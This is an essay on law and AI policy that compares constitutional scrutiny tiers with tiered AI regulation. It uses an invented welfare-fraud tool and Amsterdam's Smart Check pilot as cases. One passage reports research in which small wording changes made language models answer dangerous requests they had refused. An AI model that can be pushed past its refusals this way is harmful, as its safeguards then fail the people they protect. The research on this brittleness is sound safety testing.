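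Kent and Denning compare strict scrutiny to a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful must first show that it is safe. They compare intermediate scrutiny and Justice Marshall's sliding scale to informal cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the advantages and disadvantages of regulating. In their view, when the Court applies rational-basis review, it in effect decides that the danger to the Constitution is small or that judicial intervention would create dangers of its own.

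The comparison fits intermediate scrutiny only loosely, and the standard is more accurately seen as a less demanding version of the precautionary approach. Strict scrutiny counts as precautionary on this account because the government bears the burden of proof, which it also does under intermediate scrutiny. The Court also did little weighing of costs and benefits in *Craig*. Brennan did not estimate how many accidents the beer law might prevent or how much young men lost by it.

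The theory is more useful for explaining why tests change. The Court often sets a test before it knows much about how governments will respond, and it may add a rule when they find a way around the test. Regulators face the same problem when companies redescribe their products to stay out of a tier, so regulators should expect to revise their tiers. Still, constitutional tests and safety rules can be related without being interchangeable.

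Hardly anyone seems to have applied the courts' tests to AI regulation. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It aims to help auditors decide what to check in tools that predict reoffending, but it sorts personal traits into tiers, not AI systems. The more closely courts review the use of a trait, the more an auditor might require, such as leaving the trait out of the tool's inputs or producing equal results for different groups.

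Nguyen and colleagues found general agreement that these tools should not use race, but no agreement about sex. Pennsylvania's rules support using sex as an input, while New Jersey forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender. Nguyen and colleagues also think the court tiers suit these tools because governments use them, whereas private companies usually run hiring and lending software. Comparing court tiers with tiers of AI systems therefore requires combining two literatures that have developed mostly separately.

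### Where courts and regulators differ

A regulator that borrowed the wording of intermediate scrutiny would get its vagueness without the cases that make it tolerable. Courts decide few cases and explain them at length, and their published opinions slowly give meaning to a word like "important". The Supreme Court has decided only a few dozen constitutional cases on sex discrimination, while US agencies reported hundreds of high-impact uses of AI for 2025 alone. Hundreds of assessments that companies write for themselves and keep in their files would not make the word any clearer. The regulator could partly solve this by deciding a few typical cases each year and publishing its reasons.

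Regulators can also find problems that a court would miss. Citron (2008) proposes official quality control that could replace some adversarial procedures that automation has made ineffective. An inspector who compares 10,000 decisions may find that a tool treats women worse, which a judge may miss when one woman's case looks like a plausible mistake.

Regulators can also set numerical limits with less risk than courts, because the limits are easier to change. Congress and the president can correct an agency's rule but, as Kent and Denning point out, have no such control over the tests the Supreme Court creates. A regulator can change a maximum error rate the next year if it proves too strict, whereas a percentage fixed by a judge might bind courts for fifty years.

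A court usually reviews a law already in force, so it could examine the law's effects, whereas a regulator that acts before sale must rely on predictions. Wright, in *Wiping Away the Tiers of Judicial Scrutiny*, complains that courts rarely examine effects because they focus on whether the law was justifiable when the legislature passed it.

For AI, those predictions can be poor. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 160 dangerous requests from a standard safety test, each worded in 20 slightly different ways. Changing a few characters, such as from lower to upper case, sometimes made a model answer a request it had refused. The safety score varied with the wording by at least 5% for most of the models, and by as much as 20% for one. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models now in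 use.

Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with crash tests. Engineers understand what causes crash damage, so they know that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory for large language models. This is a good reason to keep testing a system after launch, but it doesn't justify skipping tests beforehand.

The most important difference is that intermediate scrutiny restrains a government, which can force people to obey its laws, while an AI regulator would also review private companies. If a regulator told a company that its photo-editing app was not important enough to sell, it would be deciding what people may buy. Requiring an important purpose therefore makes sense mainly for public bodies. OMB already requires something similar of federal agencies, which must compare the expected benefit of a high-impact AI use with their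 existing process.

A regulator could more easily borrow the burden of proof and place it on companies. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), economic restrictions on AI companies need only pass rational-basis review, although restrictions that affect speech may face a stricter test. A legislature therefore needs little justification to make a company prove that its product works.

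### The parts that survive

After these adjustments, a regulator is left with a test in four parts:

- Whoever wants to use the system to sort people has to justify it. If it has no evidence, or its supplier keeps the evidence secret, it loses.
- It must write down the system's purpose before testing begins and may not substitute another one when the results disappoint.
- It must show that the system serves that purpose for the people it will affect, including subgroups the regulator has named in advance.
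- It must look for less harmful ways to achieve the purpose, and adopt one that works about as well at a reasonable cost.

The search for alternatives goes beyond what courts usually require under the intermediate standard. In *Paxton*, Texas could keep its age checks even if another method would have burdened adults less. *Orr* better supports requiring a search, since the Court struck down Alabama's alimony rule partly because judges could already look at each couple's finances. A regulator can reasonably require more than a court does, because an agency can usually change how it uses software without a new law.

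The search also has a legal limit. As Ho and Xiang describe, a public agency that uses race to correct its tool may face strict scrutiny.

### A tool that flags benefit claims

Software that looks for welfare fraud is a hard case for any tier. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities adopted a partly self-learning model in 2013 to pick out childcare-benefit applicants who seemed likely to submit inaccurate claims. In January 2021, the government resigned over the childcare-benefit scandal.

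Suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit claims a year, half of them from women. In each half, 250 claims are wrongful. Caseworkers now choose 1,000 claims to investigate. The city wants to buy a tool that would make this choice instead, without using the claimant's sex.

| Method | Wrongful claims found | Men investigated needlessly | Women investigated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers choose | 200 | 400 | 400 |
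| The tool chooses | 300 | 250 | 450 |
| The tool chooses, and the city first writes to claimants with missing documents | 300 | 200 | 250 |

The city would probably win at once in an American court. The tool does not use sex, so under *Feeney* the court would apply only rational-basis review unless a challenger proved that the city meant to harm women. The four-part test, by contrast, applies because of what the tool is for, so the city would have to defend the 450.

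The burden of proof alone would rule out some real systems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Neither could have supplied the evidence in the table's second row. *The Automated State* (2024) describes critics' similar worry that secret commercial software leaves governments unable to give basic reasons for actions that impair people's rights.

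The city's written purpose is to find more wrongful claims with fewer needless investigations. If the purpose had been "to find claims like those our staff investigated before", the tool could have scored almost perfectly by copying the staff's suspicions. That justification would be circular, as Virginia's was for its military college.

The fit is good overall. The tool finds 100 more wrongful claims than the caseworkers and leads to 100 fewer needless investigations. But women would face 50 more needless investigations than they do now. The city cannot rely on the overall figures, so it has to explain this result or change it.

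Measuring the fit also burdens honest claimants. To learn how many wrongful claims the tool misses, the city has to investigate a random sample of claims. A sample of 1,000 would include about 950 honest claimants, more than caseworkers now investigate needlessly in a year. A sample of 200 would include about 190, but it would show only that between 2% and 8% of claims are wrongful.

The search for alternatives determines the outcome. The city finds that many flagged files only lack a document, such as proof of a recent move. If it writes to those claimants before opening an investigation, 200 women and 50 men clear up the problem by mail. The city may then use the tool, but only if it sends the letters first, and it has to keep checking the results for women, who still face more needless investigations than men.

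The decision is easy with these numbers. But if the letters also warned dishonest claimants, and the city found 200 wrongful claims instead of 300, it would have to weigh missing 100 wrongful claims against sparing 250 honest people an investigation. The four parts include no formula for that choice, although the city would at least have to make it openly.

Amsterdam's experience shows why the checks have to continue after launch. The Algorithm Register's automatically translated *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check, a tool that used 15 pieces of data to flag welfare applications. Amsterdam wanted to prevent unlawful payments and spare honest applicants. Its analysis before the pilot found that the tool treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive traits. When the tool flagged an application, one employee checked whether it was worth investigating,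 another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

Amsterdam revised the tool once after finding bias in tests, then tried it on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including bias against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and the city abandoned the tool.

### Notice or a license instead

If the law required only notice, the invented city would tell claimants about the tool and start using it without the letters. Notice helps people who can go elsewhere, but a claimant has only one welfare office. And a woman who knows the tool flagged her still can't tell whether it flags women too often.

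Even a detailed notice can omit what people most need to know. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check marks the tool as out of use without giving the reason, and still lists equal treatment among its advantages. A right of appeal might not reassure people much. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly.

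Licensing reverses the starting point, because nobody may use a system until an authority approves it. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) gives medicines and nuclear reactors as American examples. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed "unlawfulness by default" for many AI systems. The Federalist Society's *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations* criticizes this idea as treating software as guilty until proven innocent. A proposal from Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (2026) would reserve review before use for the systems with the greatest impact. Systems in the middle tier would need audits and human oversight, and low-risk systems would only have to be transparent.

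If the invented city needed a license for the tool, caseworkers would keep choosing which claims to investigate until the authority decided. Each year of waiting would mean 100 more missed wrongful claims and 350 more needless investigations than using the tool and the letters. The delay would still be worthwhile if the authority blocked a tool that did serious harm. But the authority would have to decide on evidence gathered before launch, and in Amsterdam that evidence looked good.

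A conditional license would work better. Kaminski recommends it because regulators can shut down a use that breaks its conditions. The four-part test followed by a limited pilot is close to a conditional license, except that no outside authority has to agree. Amsterdam stopped its own tool, but a less careful city might not have looked for the problem, so an outside authority should at least set the conditions for stopping in advance. Full licensing makes more sense for a tool that can cut off someone's income automatically than for one that chooses which files an official opens.

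### Two tiers, one test or none

Stanovsky and colleagues propose only two tiers. High-risk systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or legal decisions, would need human oversight and audits of how they perform in real use. Other systems, such as summarizing tools and image generators, would need warnings and disclaimers, much as American law requires labels on some hazardous household products. A system's field of use would determine its tier, so regulators would not have to understand how each model works.

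This plan has only one boundary, so it avoids fine distinctions of risk that current tests may be unable to measure. The US government made a similar simplification in its 2025 rules, which merged separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. But having fewer tiers makes the step between them larger, and *Skrmetti* showed how hard people argue over what triggers the higher tier when the step is large.

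The two-tier plan also keeps a form of the middle tier. Its upper tier allows a system under conditions, as the EU's high-risk tier does, but the plan has no level for bans or licenses. The hypothetical fraud tool would probably belong in the upper tier. The audits would do more than human oversight to protect the women it flags. Oversight alone would not protect them, since Amsterdam had three employees handling each flagged case and still found bias.

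Many countries use a single test of proportionality for every kind of right. The Supreme Court of Canada set out a leading version in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it unless he proved otherwise. Under the *Oakes* test, the government must show that its objective is pressing and substantial, that its method is rationally connected to that objective, that it limits the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefit outweighs the harm. The presumption failed because possessing a small amount is poor evidence of intent to sell, which made possession a bad proxy in the sense used for *Craig*.

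The last step of *Oakes*, which the four-part test lacks, requires that a measure's benefits justify its harms. Even if the city had found no gentler alternative, it would still have had to show that finding 100 more wrongful claims justified 50 more needless investigations of women. *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues) proposes a risk model based on proportionality for the EU's AI Act, because the Act's categories depend on broad fields of use and do not adjust to the particular system.

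Proportionality avoids disputes over what triggers closer scrutiny, but it makes the result harder to predict, as Marshall's sliding scale would have done. A company deciding whether to build a product cannot easily guess how an official will weigh the product's benefits against someone's privacy. Wright also objects to balancing when a policy substantially burdens a fundamental right. It seems better to use a list to decide which systems need justification, and to balance only in hard cases among those systems.

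Wright would abolish the tiers and ask mainly whether a policy has substantially advanced its aim in practice. A judge would answer yes or no, without grading the importance of the aim or the closeness of the fit. He thinks this would make it harder for judges to manipulate the result. Courts would intervene more often against useless laws, which can survive for years if a small, organized group benefits from them. The proposal somewhat weakens Grove's defense of tiers as guidance for lower courts, because a single yes-or-no question also gives guidance.

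His question gives too simple an answer when applied to the fraud tool. The tool advances the city's aim because it finds 300 wrongful claims where caseworkers found 200, and the extra burden on women doesn't change that answer. He would protect fundamental rights separately, but a woman the city investigates needlessly may not be able to show that it violated one.

His criticism of fit is more valuable. He points out that counting the people a rule wrongly covers does not show how badly it hurts them. A needless investigation may mean one phone call or three months without benefits, and the table above counts them equally. A regulator should therefore record both how many flags are wrong and what happens to people after they are flagged.

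In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch also doubts that AI needs its own comprehensive scheme. He argues that the EU's AI Act and the proposed American moratorium on state AI laws both undermine their own aims. He would add a few low-cost safeguards, such as thorough documentation and clear accountability, to existing law on liability and discrimination. Good records would help a claimant who sued the invented city. But someone would have to sue first, and the women the tool flags may have no reason to suspect a pattern, so documentation would be more useful as part of a middle tier than in place of one.

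### Kaminski's objection

Kaminski raises a more basic doubt about treating AI's harms as risks. Risk regulation addresses harm across whole populations, so a large benefit to many people can hide a grave harm to a few. It works best for measurable harms, such as crashes and wrong doses of medicine. It is poorly suited to injuries to dignity, privacy or autonomy, and to discrimination, where people disagree even about what counts. It also usually provides no compensation when prevention fails.

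She adds that numbers can make a political choice look technical. The invented city investigates 1,000 claims a year. That number looks like a software setting, but it determines how many honest people the city will investigate. Risk regulation also tends to assume that someone will use the technology once engineers have fixed it. The algorithm researcher Hilde Weerts suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it. A clearer application form might prevent more wrongful claims than any tool finds, but an auditor who examines only the tool would not discover this.

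Part of the reply is that human officials also have well-documented errors and biases, as Coglianese and Lai emphasize in *Assessing Automated Administration*. If the city rejects the tool, caseworkers will go on needlessly investigating 400 men and 400 women each year. Dignity is at stake in those investigations too. This argument supports comparing a tool with the existing process, but it does not excuse a city for choosing either when it has a better option.

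The court standard provides a stronger reply because part of it does not depend on measurement. In *Frontiero*, the Air Force defended its rule only as a convenience. The plurality doubted that the rule saved money, but considered convenience an insufficient reason even if it did. A regulator could likewise tell a welfare office that saving staff time does not justify automatically flagging claimants as suspicious, however accurate the tool. That reply works only for public bodies. A regulator would seldom reject the purpose of a private lender or employer, so the objection still largely holds for them.

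Kaminski herself accepts that risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, and she notes that the EU's data protection law combines it with individual rights. A middle tier could combine them too. If the city wrongly stopped someone's benefits because of a flag, that person could have the right to a prompt human review, back payment and compensation for the harm. The city would also learn from these claims about harms its monitoring had missed.
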